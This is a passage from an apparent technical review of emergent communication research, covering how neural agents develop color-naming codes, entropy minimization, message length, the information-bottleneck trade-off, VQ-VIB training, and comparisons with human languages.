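Here pᵢ is the probability that the speaker gives to the word, and gᵢ is a random number that the program draws afresh for each message. A higher temperature, τ, makes the blend more even. Suppose there were only two words, and the first was ahead of the second by 3 after the random numbers had been added. The message would be 95% the first word at τ = 1, 65% at τ = 5 and 57% at τ = 10.

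A blend of words can convey more than a single word because its proportions can change gradually with the color. At a high temperature, the agents therefore learn with an almost continuous signal. After training, every speaker uses single words, so any difference between the codes comes from how the agents learned.

The researchers launched 60 runs at each temperature (τ = 1, 5 and 10) and 180 runs with REINFORCE, which fails more often. REINFORCE produced the simplest codes, and complexity rose with temperature. Codes also became less efficient as messages became smoother, most clearly at τ = 10. The 60 codes that closely matched human languages came from training at τ = 1, where messages are nearly but not fully discrete.

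The comparison between temperatures is stronger evidence than the comparison with REINFORCE, because the game and the networks stay the same and complexity still changes in the predicted direction. Switching to REINFORCE changes the whole learning method. Its high failure rate also makes the analyzed runs a more selected group. If complex codes are harder to learn by trial and error, the runs that would have produced them may be the ones that failed. Chaabouni and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a stronger pressure toward simplicity, which makes it harder for the agents to reach a working code. In favor of their view, their version of REINFORCE includes a standard bonus for varied word choice, which should make codes more complex if it has any effect.

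The temperature results also show that using CIELAB is not enough to bring successful agents near the efficiency frontier, though it may be necessary. CIELAB supplies the networks' input, determines which distractors are allowed and enters the efficiency score. The game never requires agents to separate very similar colors, so it favors codes that group neighbors together, and such codes tend to score well. But the agents trained at τ = 10 had the same inputs, distractors and scoring, and their codes were clearly less efficient.

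The results count against the capacity explanation. If the codes were simple because the networks were small, larger networks should have produced more complex ones. Listener size made no significant difference, and larger speakers produced simpler codes, but only when the channel was discrete. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that sending information through a discrete channel is hard, so a larger speaker uses its extra computing power to find a code that needs fewer bits. They did not test this mechanism directly.

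Most of the agents in Kågebäck and colleagues' 2020 experiment trained with continuous messages, lists of 50 weights, but still developed small vocabularies. Noise in the channel explains how this result fits with the importance of discreteness. The program added random noise with a variance of 0.1 to each weight. If the speaker puts all the weight on one word for one color and all of it on another word for a second color, the two messages are about 4.5 times as far apart as the typical noise in a single weight, and the listener can easily tell them apart. If the speaker mixes the two words 60–40 for one color and 40–60 for the other, the difference is smaller than the noise. The speaker therefore does better by putting the weight on one word, and the researchers report that messages do become concentrated in this way during training.

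Kågebäck and colleagues also trained some agents with fully discrete messages. They compared codes by the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when two codes agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they are identical. Among six-word codes, the average agreement between those from discrete and continuous training was 0.49, nearly as high as the agreement within each kind (0.52 for discrete and 0.54 for continuous). The experiments suggest that to produce simple codes, the channel used in training has to make fine gradations hard to transmit, and that noise can do this as well as separate words.

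### Entropy minimization in other games

Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient categorization is "a general property of discrete communication systems" and does not depend on human biology. Tasks other than color naming would be a natural test of this claim.

The idea came from earlier work by members of the same group. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) designed games in which they could calculate how much information the listener needs. In one, the speaker sees a whole number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits, and the listener sees only some of the digits and must recover the full number. If the listener sees five digits, it needs three bits from the speaker. The speaker has 1,024 symbols, so it could transmit the entire number every time.

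The researchers measured how varied the messages were by their entropy, in bits. After training, a speaker always sends the same message for the same input, so the entropy equals the information the messages carry about the input. In successful runs, the entropy stayed close to the minimum the game required. The speaker saw all eight digits in every version of the game, but its messages carried more information only when the listener was missing more digits.

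A second game used images of two handwritten digits side by side. The researchers grouped the 100 possible combinations into between 2 and 100 equal-sized classes, and the listener had to name the class. With four classes, for example, the listener needed 2 bits of information. The messages again usually carried little more than the listener needed. In both games, lower temperatures brought the messages closer to that minimum.

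During training, the entropy of the messages fell toward the minimum the task required when it began above that level and rose when it began below it, so these simple codes are not just left over from a simple starting point.

In one exception in the number game, the speaker's messages still carried considerable information even though the listener already saw all eight digits. When Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled the messages so that they no longer matched the inputs, the listener did almost equally well, because it had been ignoring them. The pressure toward simplicity therefore works only on messages that the listener uses, and a regular link between signals and inputs does not prove that the signals communicate anything. A translator could give such messages a good reading and still be wrong about their role.

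Kharitonov and colleagues also tested what the channel prevents agents from learning. They assigned random labels to the training images, so agents could succeed only by memorizing them. Networks without a discrete channel did this almost perfectly within 150 passes through the data, while agents with a nearly discrete channel (τ = 1) were still well below 20% accuracy after 200. Adding a layer before the channel helped the agents memorize, but adding one after it helped much less. This resembles the color experiment, in which only the capacity of the speaker, which processes information before the channel, mattered.

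These results support the general claim about simplicity more directly than the one about efficiency, because a simple code can still convey almost nothing. In the number and image games, the researchers kept only runs with at least 98% or 99% accuracy, so any code with low entropy had to convey what the task required in few bits. Color has no fixed minimum of information needed for success, since every extra distinction makes the listener's reconstruction a little more accurate.

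Simplicity can also lead agents away from human concepts. Kharitonov and colleagues cite a study by Bouchacourt and Baroni in which agents learned to tell apart two photographs drawn from about 500 categories, such as cats and dogs. The agents' code referred to low-level properties of the images and had no words for the categories. Naming one of 500 equally common categories takes about 9 bits, whereas comparing a property such as the average brightness of two pictures takes only a few. Kharitonov and colleagues conclude that agents will not develop a richer code than their task requires.

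### Why efficient agents send very long messages

All the color agents sent a single symbol per message, so they could not waste symbols. Agents that can choose the length of their messages use far more symbols than they need. In human languages, common words tend to be shorter than rare ones, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether networks develop it too. Their speaker received one of 1,000 inputs, the most common of which came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousandth as often. The speaker could send up to 30 symbols, including a final one to mark the end of the message, and the listener had to identify the input.

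The agents succeeded with a code that reverses the human pattern. Nearly all messages were long, and the most common inputs had the longest. Before training, the speakers had no preference for long messages and behaved like someone hitting keys at random. The researchers therefore traced the pattern to the listener, because longer messages are easier for it to tell apart. The reward gave the speaker no reason to be brief. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the code began to follow Zipf's law. According to the paper, people in laboratory games also prefer longer messages when these require no extra effort.

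The size of the alphabet also affects message length. *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (2023) uses the same set-up and points out that a speaker choosing symbols at random from an alphabet of 40 would take 40 symbols on average to reach the end marker. Agents with a large alphabet therefore tend to produce long messages from the start.

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, measured how much of this length is useful. Standard agents' messages averaged 29.6 symbols out of a possible 30. The researchers replaced each symbol at random and found that only 11% of symbols, about three per message, affected the listener's answer. To shorten the messages, they penalized the speaker for length, but only after it had begun to communicate well, because an earlier penalty led to a poor code. They also made the listener guess after every symbol and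 rewarded it for being right early. The average length fell to 5.49 symbols, and common inputs had the shortest messages. Both changes were necessary to reach the efficiency of human word lengths.

These findings do not contradict entropy minimization, because length and information are different quantities. If each of the 1,000 inputs has its own message, the messages carry about 7.5 bits on average whether they are two symbols long or thirty. The IB measures information, so it does not penalize the extra symbols. But the findings do limit the claim about discrete communication, because a discrete channel can keep the information in a code low without making the code short or easy to use. To develop short messages, the agents needed a penalty that resembles human effort. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review of the field, reaches the same conclusion about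 Zipf's law.

It is debatable whether the long messages are surprising. According to NeurIPS's 2019 decision on *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, one reviewer thought they followed directly from the reward structure. That is a fair point, and it makes the contrast with color more interesting, because the color agents' reward did not depend on complexity either, yet their codes came out simple.

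Chaabouni and colleagues argue from that contrast that efficiency in color naming cannot be due only to effort-saving habits specific to living things. Their experiments show that networks can be efficient without such habits, but not that people's color words are efficient for the same reason. The researchers acknowledge having no direct evidence of how human language became discrete or what changed when it did. They propose experiments in which people communicate by drawings, whistles or gestures, which can vary continuously, to see whether naming becomes more efficient as the signals become more discrete.

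### Recent tests

Later work has mostly examined the general claim indirectly. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) ran a referential game with many settings, including 411 runs with randomly chosen settings. The objects were lists of attributes, and the messages could be up to 40 symbols long. Entropy and success had a correlation of 0.57. This is expected, because agents that succeed more often have to transmit more information. If agents also minimized entropy, their codes would lie near the lowest entropy possible for their level of success. Boldt and Mortensen would not describe their results as "any strict sort of entropy minimization", and they consider the question open.

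Their study is not a close replication. They measured the entropy of individual symbols rather than the information that whole messages carry about the input, and they varied many settings at once, whereas Kharitonov and colleagues kept only highly successful runs. Still, it suggests that the tidy results of the earlier games may not extend to longer messages and less carefully chosen settings.

Boldt and Mortensen found a clearer pattern when they trained a language model on each code and then tested how well it learned human languages. Among codes that helped equally, the agents' codes tended to have close to the lowest entropy observed, while artificial languages that the researchers generated by fixed rules often had higher entropy. How much a code helps reflects its statistical similarity to human text and doesn't depend on what its symbols mean, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone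 could translate the code.

In the most similar recent experiments on color, *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) and the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, agents first learned English color names and then played a game that rewarded only success. In the follow-up, playing the game generally increased the number of different color words that the speakers used. Rare words add little to complexity, so this increase is weak evidence against a pressure toward simplicity. The listener also had to pick the target out of three chips that were sometimes very similar, so the task itself may have required more words. Because these agents started with English color names, the experiment does not test whether agents that start without words would again settle on codes as simple as those of 2020 and 2021.

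## Training agents to balance usefulness, informativeness and complexity

Chaabouni and colleagues could change the complexity of their agents' codes only indirectly, by choosing harder distractors or making messages less discrete. Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (2022), controlled complexity directly. They trained agents to succeed at the task, but also rewarded codes that let the listener reconstruct the speaker's meaning and penalized complex ones. By adjusting one weight, they could move agents along the part of the efficiency frontier where human languages lie. The resulting codes matched human languages much better than those of agents trained for success alone. But the added training terms come from the information bottleneck (IB), the same principle that defines the frontier, so the agents' efficiency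 is less surprising than in the earlier experiments.

### Utility and informativeness

*Utility* is success at a particular task. *Informativeness* is how well the listener can recover the speaker's meaning, whatever the task. Zaslavsky and colleagues call this accuracy, but Tucker and colleagues renamed it because "accuracy" could also mean the share of rounds that agents win.

*Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, the longer 2025 account of this work, uses a driving example to distinguish usefulness from informativeness. A passenger has only two words for telling an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. If all that matters is whether the car is going straight, the best words mean "straight", for a narrow range of acceptable angles, and "veering", for the rest. If the driver has to reconstruct the angle itself, the best words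 each cover half the circle, as "left" and "right" do. Those words would help with turning, but not with telling whether the car is going straight.

Usefulness and informativeness diverge further as the range of acceptable angles shrinks. Suppose all angles are equally likely. If a tenth of the circle counts as straight, the words "straight" and "veering" carry about 0.47 bits on average. If only a hundredth does, they carry about 0.08 bits. Two words that each cover half the circle carry 1 bit regardless of the acceptable range. A code can therefore be perfect for its task but convey almost nothing useful for another task.

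### The three-term objective

Tucker and colleagues train the speaker and listener together to maximize

λ_U E[U(x, y)] − λ_I E[D[m‖m̂]] − λ_C I(M;W)

Here x is the true state of the world, such as the target color, and y is the listener's action. U(x, y) is the reward for that action, D[m‖m̂] is the mismatch between the speaker's meaning and the listener's reconstruction, and I(M;W) is complexity. E is the average over many rounds, and the experimenter chooses the three weights λ.

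Agents trained only for utility can settle on a code that works only for their task. If the objective rewards only informativeness, the best code has a separate word for everything the speaker can distinguish. If it only penalizes complexity, the best code conveys nothing. Setting λ_U to 0 leaves the IB trade-off, with β equal to λ_I/λ_C.

In the ring of four hues (red, yellow, green and blue), the choice of code depends on the weights. Suppose the speaker has only two words and the listener must say whether the speaker means red.

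| Two-word code | Task success | Mismatch (bits) | Complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow / green and blue | 75% | 0.31 | 1 |
| Red / all other hues | 100% | 0.34 | 0.81 |

With λ_U = 0, λ_I = 1 and λ_C = 0.1, the code that splits the ring evenly scores −0.41, slightly better than the −0.43 for the code with a word for red. Once λ_U exceeds about 0.06, the code with a word for red scores better, so a task can move category boundaries even when its weight is small.

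### How VQ-VIB works

Computing the objective exactly is impractical for large domains, so Tucker and colleagues developed the *vector-quantized variational information bottleneck* (VQ-VIB), a training method that uses approximations. In the color game, a round runs as follows:

1. The speaker receives the target color with random noise added. Its network, the encoder, computes the center and spread of a bell curve in an abstract space, which had 32 dimensions in the 2022 experiment.
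2. The program draws a random point, z, from that bell curve.
3. The speaker has a *codebook*, a fixed number of vectors (points in the same space) whose positions it learns during training. It sends the vector nearest to z, and this vector serves as the word.
4. A network called the decoder computes a reconstruction of the color from the vector.
5. Another network chooses between the target and the distractor. In the 2022 version it works from the vector, and in the 2025 version from the decoder's reconstruction.

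A small change in the encoder usually leaves the nearest codebook vector, and therefore the message, unchanged, so the training algorithm can't calculate how to adjust the encoder from the message. Instead, it calculates the adjustments as if z itself had been sent. Two extra terms in the training objective pull each z and its nearest codebook vector together, which keeps the error from this substitution small.

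To measure informativeness, the program uses the squared distance between the color and its reconstruction. In *Supplementary Material for Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, Tucker, Levy and colleagues prove that half the average squared distance, plus a constant, is never less than the true average mismatch. An ideal listener would hold a blend of several bell curves, one for each color the word might mean, while the decoder gives a single point, ideally the average of those colors. The researchers suggest that this simpler listener may also be a more plausible model of people.

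For complexity, the program relies on two inequalities:

I(M;W) ≤ I(M;Z) ≤ E[D[q(z|m)‖r(z)]]

The left inequality holds because the word depends on the color only through z, so it can't carry more information about the color than z does. On the right, q(z|m) is the speaker's bell curve for a given meaning and r(z) is a standard bell curve with center 0 and variance 1. The penalty is how far the speaker's curves depart from the standard one. In one dimension, for a curve with center μ and variance σ², it is

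(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / (2 ln 2) bits

If every color produces the standard curve, the penalty is 0 and z carries no information about the color. A color whose curve has the same spread but is centered at 2 has a penalty of about 2.9 bits. Raising λ_C therefore pushes the curves for different colors closer together. As they overlap more, more colors share words and some words fall out of use, although the codebook stays the same size.

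The IB objective does not determine how many words a code should have. If a speaker replaces "blue" with two synonyms and picks between them at random, neither complexity nor informativeness changes. Tucker and colleagues add a small penalty on the variety of words to favor the smallest of these equally good codes. According to the 2025 paper, this penalty also biases agents toward more human-like naming at a given complexity, so it partly explains the resemblance.

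VQ-VIB's messages differ from standard *one-hot* messages, which are lists of numbers with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. All one-hot messages are equally far apart, so a word for orange is no closer to a word for yellow than to a word for blue. In VQ-VIB's learned codebook, similar colors can have nearby vectors, so what the listener learns about one word can carry over to its neighbors.

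The *vector-quantized variational autoencoder* (VQ-VAE), an earlier method, also has a learned codebook, but its encoder always maps a given color to the same point. Without a spread, σ² is 0 and the penalty above is infinite, so the penalty can't be used for training. Only the size of the codebook limits a VQ-VAE's complexity. VQ-VIB's randomness lets experimenters penalize complexity gradually. In a second version of VQ-VIB, the encoder computes z without randomness and then picks a word at random, favoring those nearest to z. The two versions performed similarly on color.

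### The color experiment

In the 2022 experiment, the speaker had 330 codebook vectors, one for every World Color Survey (WCS) chip. The noise had a variance of 64 in CIELAB, the value that Zaslavsky and colleagues used for human uncertainty about color. Tucker and colleagues write that the program drew the target and distractor independently from the need distribution that Zaslavsky and colleagues had estimated from human color naming, but in the supplement they describe the draws as uniform.

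The researchers set λ_U and λ_I to 1 and trained five pairs of agents from different random starts. For the first 50 epochs, or stages of training, they applied no complexity penalty so that the agents could learn to communicate. Over the next 40, they raised the penalty's weight, λ_C, in small steps. All this took about three minutes on a desktop computer.

As λ_C rose, the agents merged categories and their codes became simpler. The codes stayed just below the frontier and covered the range of complexity found in the WCS. In the 2025 paper, one of the simpler codes had five words and resembled the color naming system of Ifugao, a language of the Philippines. A more complex code from the same kind of training resembled the system of Chiquitano, a Bolivian language.

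The table combines the main results of both papers. The gNID column gives the average distance from each WCS language to the closest code that the agents produced, and efficiency loss is the average shortfall from the frontier. Lower values are better on both measures.

| System | Training objective | Paper | gNID | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB | All three terms | 2022 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
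| One-hot | All three terms | 2022 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| VQ-VIB | Utility only | 2022 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| VQ-VIB | All three terms | 2025 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| One-hot | Utility only | 2025 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| VQ-VAE | Utility only | 2025 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| IB-optimal systems | – | Both | 0.18 | 0 |

The agents' resemblance to human languages comes from the training objective, not the codebook. One-hot agents trained with the utility, informativeness and complexity terms matched human languages as well as VQ-VIB agents did, while VQ-VIB agents trained for utility alone matched them poorly. The 2025 comparison alone could suggest that VQ-VIB itself is responsible, because its one-hot agents were trained without the informativeness and complexity terms. At the same complexity, though, VQ-VIB agents won more rounds of the game than one-hot agents did.

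The gap between 0.42 and 0.16 reflects the narrow range of complexity in utility-trained agents' codes, as well as misplaced category boundaries. Raising λ_C step by step yields codes at many levels of complexity, so most human languages can be compared with a code of similar complexity. Agents trained for utility alone converge on a narrow range, which leaves many languages without a close match. Tucker and colleagues cite this lack of diversity in explaining the poor score. For the 2025 baselines, they could vary complexity only by fixing different codebook sizes in advance.

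The claim that the agents are more human-like than the IB-optimal systems is weaker, because the difference is only 0.02 or 0.03. Zaslavsky and colleagues also reported 0.18 in 2018, but they compared each language with the optimal system at that language's own β, without searching for the closest match. If Tucker and colleagues reused that figure, the comparison is biased in the agents' favor.

The supplement also reports experiments that varied λ_I without a lasting penalty on complexity. The complexity of one-hot codes rose from roughly 2.3 bits at λ_I = 0 to 3.0 at λ_I = 1, whereas one word per chip would take up to 8.4. Noise explains part of the shortfall, since the speaker can't reliably tell neighboring chips apart. The rest fits Kharitonov and colleagues' finding that agents tend toward simple codes even without a penalty on complexity. One-hot agents often failed to learn any useful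 code unless the researchers penalized complexity slightly for the first 30 epochs, and the researchers don't explain why.

Tucker and colleagues also found that the codebook vectors in the more complex codes formed a hue circle with black and white in the middle, much like the arrangement psychologists have derived from people's judgments of how similar color words are. They suggest that VQ-VIB might help explain how people come to represent color meanings this way. But the agents' input came from CIELAB, which already has this layout, so the agents only had to preserve it.

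### The circularity objection

Carlsson and colleagues point out that these agents became efficient and human-like by optimizing a function based on the IB objective, and they ask whether processes independent of IB can achieve both. Training rewards the agents for the same two quantities that define the frontier, so coming close to it shows that the training worked, not that communication makes codes efficient. It is also unsurprising that the codes span the human range of complexity, since the researchers moved them through it by raising λ_C.

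The objection is correct about efficiency, but the baselines make it less important. Agents trained for utility alone had losses of 0.06 to 0.11, lower than the human average of 0.18 that Zaslavsky and colleagues found with the same kind of measure. Training for success in the game was enough to make these codes efficient. The informativeness and complexity terms mainly made the codes more varied and more like human ones.

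Resemblance to human languages is more informative because the objective does not measure it, and a code can be efficient without resembling any human language. The gNID scores could therefore have been poor. Still, they are not independent of the IB theory or of human data. The optimal systems already resemble human ones, so agents close to the optimum can resemble them too. The resemblance between optimal and human systems also depends heavily on the need distribution that Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated from color naming. If the agents trained on this distribution, it gave them some information about human naming.

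The experiment also shows that agents can learn such codes from individual conversations. Tucker and colleagues' agents see a few colors at a time and adjust their networks after each batch of rounds, using only approximations of the IB terms. A program that computes the IB frontier, by contrast, uses the probabilities of all colors and words at once. The agents were not guaranteed to succeed, and some one-hot agents failed.

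The learning is less local than it sounds, however, because in the main runs the training algorithm traces the listener's mistakes back through the message and into the speaker's network. Nothing like this happens in human conversation. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with REINFORCE, the trial-and-error method, and got similar results after raising λ_I to 50. But in the 2022 design, the speaker still received detailed corrections from the decoder. The informativeness term also compares what the speaker saw with what the listener reconstructed, and people can't inspect each other's minds to do this. The 2025 paper acknowledges that it is unclear how human speakers could estimate informativeness. It suggests studying agents with many tasks at once, which might show whether informativeness can come from the need to be useful in varied situations.

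Chaabouni and colleagues varied the game to get codes of different complexity, and Tucker and colleagues varied the complexity weight, λ_C, but neither method explains why one human community has five color words and another eleven. The agents' codes also develop by losing distinctions as λ_C rises, whereas Berlin and Kay proposed that languages gain color terms over time.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik recommend checking whether a computational explanation still holds when its idealizing assumptions are weakened. The main such assumption here is the IB objective, and Carlsson and colleagues obtained efficient, human-like color systems without it.

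### Informativeness beyond the training task

If informativeness helps with any task, agents trained for it should cope better with unfamiliar situations. The 2025 paper tests this with ManyNames, a set of 25,000 photographs whose target objects were each named by about 36 English speakers. The researchers chose 20% of the most common names, trained agents only on the matching images, and then tested them on images that nobody had given any of those names. Agents with a higher λ_I identified more of these new images, but alignment with English word meanings was best at an intermediate level of informativeness.

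Informativeness also helped agents learn. In a simulated two-dimensional world, the speaker saw a target location and sent one message to a listener that had to travel there. For every kind of message tested, increasing λ_I led to faster learning and higher rewards.

### From words in context to a shared lexicon

People often choose a word according to what else is in view. "Player" may be enough to pick out a baseball player from a crowd, but not from a teammate. Tucker and colleagues found similar behavior when the speaker could see the distractor as well as the target. The speaker made finer distinctions among oranges and yellows when the distractor was orange, and among purples when it was purple. They had no human naming data for this game to compare with the result.

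Words also have meanings that people share outside any particular situation. In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication* (2024), Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues asked whether a vocabulary with such meanings can arise from conversations in context. For each image in ManyNames, they used an object detector to find a second object that looked similar to the named one. In a baseball photograph, the pair might be a batter and another player. Both agents saw both objects, but only the speaker knew which was the target. The researchers chose the target at random so that the named object was not always the right answer.

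After training, the researchers removed the context. The speaker saw one object and named it, and the listener had to reconstruct it from the word alone. People had named the objects in a similar task, so the researchers could compare the agents' words with English.

They trained 270 pairs of agents, varying the weights on usefulness, informativeness and complexity, which always added up to 1. Each speaker had 3,000 codebook vectors. The table compares the agents that best matched English with agents trained on only one of these three terms. Resemblance is measured with NID, the older version of gNID, so the scores are not directly comparable with those for color.

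| Training objective | Success in context | NID from English | Difference in vocabulary size | Difference in complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 95% | 0.84 | 559 words | 1.76 |
| Informativeness only | 83% | 0.60 | 1,687 words | 2.80 |
| Low complexity only | 58% | 0.99 | 381 words | 5.21 |
| Best match to English | 72% | 0.55 | 22 words | 1.48 |

Agents trained for utility alone were the most successful in context, but their words matched English poorly. Training for informativeness alone brought the words closer to English but produced far too many of them. The closest match to English came from weights of 0.005 for utility, 0.98 for informativeness and 0.015 for complexity. Agents trained with these weights succeeded less often than those trained for utility alone. Gualdoni and colleagues consider this realistic, because people restricted to single words don't always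 succeed at this task either.

Gualdoni and colleagues conclude that all three pressures are needed for human-like words. The evidence is good for informativeness and complexity but weaker for utility. With a utility weight of 0.005, raising success from 58% to 95% would improve the objective by only about 0.002. Reconstruction error is 0.32 for agents trained only for low complexity and 0.13 for those trained only for informativeness, and reducing it from the first value to the second would improve the objective by about 0.19. The table also lacks the most relevant comparison, the best code trained with informativeness and complexity but no utility.

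It is also debatable how far context produced the shared vocabulary. Throughout training, the decoder had to reconstruct the target from the word alone, so the informativeness term rewarded words that could be understood without context. The experiment shows that agents can develop such words while using them in context, but not that the context produced them. The agents trained for utility alone had the highest success in context but matched English poorly, so success evidently did not require such words.

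Even the best match is moderate. On 1,035 images of typical objects, NID fell from 0.55 to 0.45, and Gualdoni and colleagues suggest that the agents may have invented extra words for unusual objects, which people also find hard to categorize. The researchers chose the best weights by how well the codes fit English, the only language tested, so other languages would be a stricter test. The agents also saw the objects through a vision network trained on labeled categories, which may have given them some human concepts. Gualdoni and colleagues reply that most of their agents used this network and still developed codes unlike human language. The network alone therefore does not produce the match, but the agents may still have needed it.

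## Why an efficient system need not be human-like

Agents trained only to win their games came about as close to the efficiency frontier as human languages do, but their categories matched human ones less well. The ring of four hues shows how this can happen. In one code, word A covers red and yellow, and word B covers green and blue. Another code moves both boundaries one step along the ring, so A covers yellow and green, and B covers blue and red. Both codes have a complexity of 1 bit and an accuracy of 0.19 bits. No code that gives each hue one of two words is more accurate.

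Someone who hears A from a speaker of the first code learns that the hue is red or yellow. The second code has different words for red and yellow, so the listener can only guess which one a speaker of that code would use. The two codes share no information, and the gNID between them is 1, the maximum. They are equally efficient because moving a code one step around the ring changes which hues it groups together, but not how often its words occur or how well they fit. This holds only if the hues are evenly spaced and equally needed.

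### Ties and near-ties

Neither of these codes is exactly optimal, since the coin-toss system is more accurate at the same complexity. But exactly optimal systems can also tie with each other. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, describe a circle of walking directions in which all directions come up equally often and speakers treat opposite directions as alike. With β at about 9.11, they found an optimal system with two words, one for going straight (forward or backward) and one for turning (left or right). Since nothing in the set-up favors those four directions, a system rotated by 45 degrees would score exactly the same. Knowing which word one system uses for a direction would not help predict which word the other uses.

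Near-ties are more common than exact ties because the information bottleneck (IB) trade-off is a non-convex problem. "Non-convex" here describes the search for the best system, not the shape of the categories. In a convex problem, a blend of two solutions never scores worse than their average, but on the ring it can. Suppose a speaker tosses a coin before each word to choose between the two codes, and the listener doesn't see the result. Yellow is always called A and blue is always called B, but red and green are each called A or B with equal probability. Complexity falls to 0.5 bits and accuracy to 0.09. With β at 10, each original code scores −0.89 and the blend scores −0.44, which is worse because lower scores are better.

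A learner that has two words and improves by small steps can therefore settle close to whichever split it started near, because the direct route to the other split passes through worse codes. Neural networks and the programs that estimate the frontier both improve by small steps.

Color leaves much more room for near-ties than the ring does. There are 5³³⁰ ways to give each of the 330 chips one of five words, a number with 231 digits. Many of these systems differ very little in efficiency. For example, a chip on the boundary between two categories fits both words about equally well, so moving it to the other word barely changes the system's efficiency. It is harder to tell whether systems that differ a lot can also be nearly tied.

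### Efficient systems made at random

Carlsson and colleagues tested this by generating artificial color systems. For each system, they picked between 3 and 10 chips at random as prototypes, one for each word. The probability that a speaker calls chip c by word w is

S(w|c) ∝ exp(−η d²)

where d is the CIELAB distance from the chip to the word's prototype. The number η controls how sharp the boundaries are, and the researchers drew it at random between 0.001 and 0.005 for each system. If a chip is 20 units from one prototype, 30 from another and far from the rest, the speaker uses the nearer word 62% of the time at the softest setting and 92% at the sharpest. The researchers kept only systems within the complexity range of the World Color Survey (WCS) languages and generated 100 for each number of words, 800 in all.

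All 800 systems were close to the frontier, with a median ε of 0.09, and they tended to be more efficient than the WCS languages. But 38% of them were unlike any WCS language, with a gNID of at least 0.29 from the closest one.

The random systems' strong performance is less surprising given that their formula resembles the one for optimal systems. In both, a word's probability falls exponentially as its fit gets worse. For two bell curves of equal width, the mismatch in the optimal formula is proportional to the squared distance between their centers, which is the quantity the random formula uses. The random systems therefore have soft boundaries of roughly the optimal kind, and chance mainly determines where the prototypes lie. In the less efficient random systems of Zaslavsky and colleagues, by contrast, each category had its own shape and width, so a broad category could absorb many of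 its neighbors' colors.

Human naming data contain noise and the artificial systems don't, which may explain part of the artificial systems' advantage over real languages. The 2018 study offers some evidence for this: when Zaslavsky and colleagues counted only each language's main color terms, average ε fell from 0.18 to 0.14. But noise can't explain the more important comparison, between random systems that resemble a WCS language and those that don't, because neither group contains any. The dissimilar systems were slightly more efficient (p = 0.019 in a one-sided test), so among these systems, at least, there is no sign that efficiency favors the human-like ones.

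The existence of such systems is better supported than the 38% figure, which depends on a threshold of 0.29 chosen using hand-picked examples. A less arbitrary threshold could be based on the WCS data, for example the typical distance between a language and its nearest neighbor.

The dissimilar systems also differ from human languages far less than the two codes on the ring differ from each other. Their average gNID from the closest WCS language was 0.38, so someone who knew that language could make many good guesses about the artificial system, but would often be wrong about where its categories end.

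These results may explain what Chaabouni and colleagues saw in their agents' codes. In the main article, they write that the networks balance accuracy and complexity in a way "not radically different" from that of human languages. In the supplement, after comparing the color categories in detail, they write that the networks' categories "depart to some extent from those typically defined by human color naming". Carlsson and colleagues quote the supplement's wording and conclude that the codes were "not particularly similar to human ones", which is a stronger claim. But Tucker and colleagues' agents trained for success alone were also efficient without closely matching human languages, though partly because their codes varied so little in complexity.

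### Convexity and ease of learning

Networks and people both form convex categories, so convexity is a possible explanation for the human-like features that efficiency doesn't explain. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has long argued that most simple words for properties pick out convex regions of a conceptual space, and in 2024 he suggested that convexity helps make communication efficient. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik found that a neural network learns convex color categories more easily than non-convex ones, and they argued that ease of learning helps explain why human categories are convex.

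Carlsson and colleagues tested both ideas on their hue-only systems, which divide the color chart into vertical strips. They made systems with 3 to 10 words, each covering about the same number of chips. To measure how easy a system is to learn, they trained a new network on 300 examples of named colors and calculated the gNID between the system it learned and the original. The examples never covered every chip, so the network scored well only if it filled in the gaps correctly. The researchers averaged the results over 10 runs.

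The networks learned the hue-only and random systems at least as well as the human ones, and all three kinds of system were highly convex, so neither learnability nor convexity distinguishes human systems from the artificial ones. Efficiency distinguishes human systems from the hue-only ones, but not from the random ones. Hue-only systems are less efficient because each word covers a strip of chips and leaves the listener unsure about lightness. A more compact category with the same number of chips would narrow the color down further.

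Gärdenfors and the linguist Gerhard Jäger told Carlsson and colleagues that they are comfortable treating convexity as necessary but not sufficient for a human-like category. Imel and Zaslavsky doubt that it is even necessary. In their example of walking directions, one word covers forward and backward, and another covers left and right. This system is optimal but not convex, because left lies between forward and backward but has a different word. Optimal color systems are mostly convex, with occasional exceptions. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that breaking convexity makes the system more efficient in those cases. They may be right, but the program that estimates the frontier can miss the best solution, so some of the exceptions could be search errors.

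A convex system can also be useless. Suppose that people only ever talk about two hues on the ring, red and yellow. If one word covers red and yellow and the other covers green and blue, the speaker always uses the same word and the listener learns nothing. If the boundary instead falls between red and yellow, a speaker who perceives the hues exactly conveys 1 bit. Imel and Zaslavsky prove that for every convex system on a circle, there is a pattern of need under which that system is useless in this way but another convex system with the same number of words is as informative as possible. They acknowledge that the useless system also has zero complexity, so it is trivially efficient by the IB measure. It is inefficient only if complexity means the number of words.

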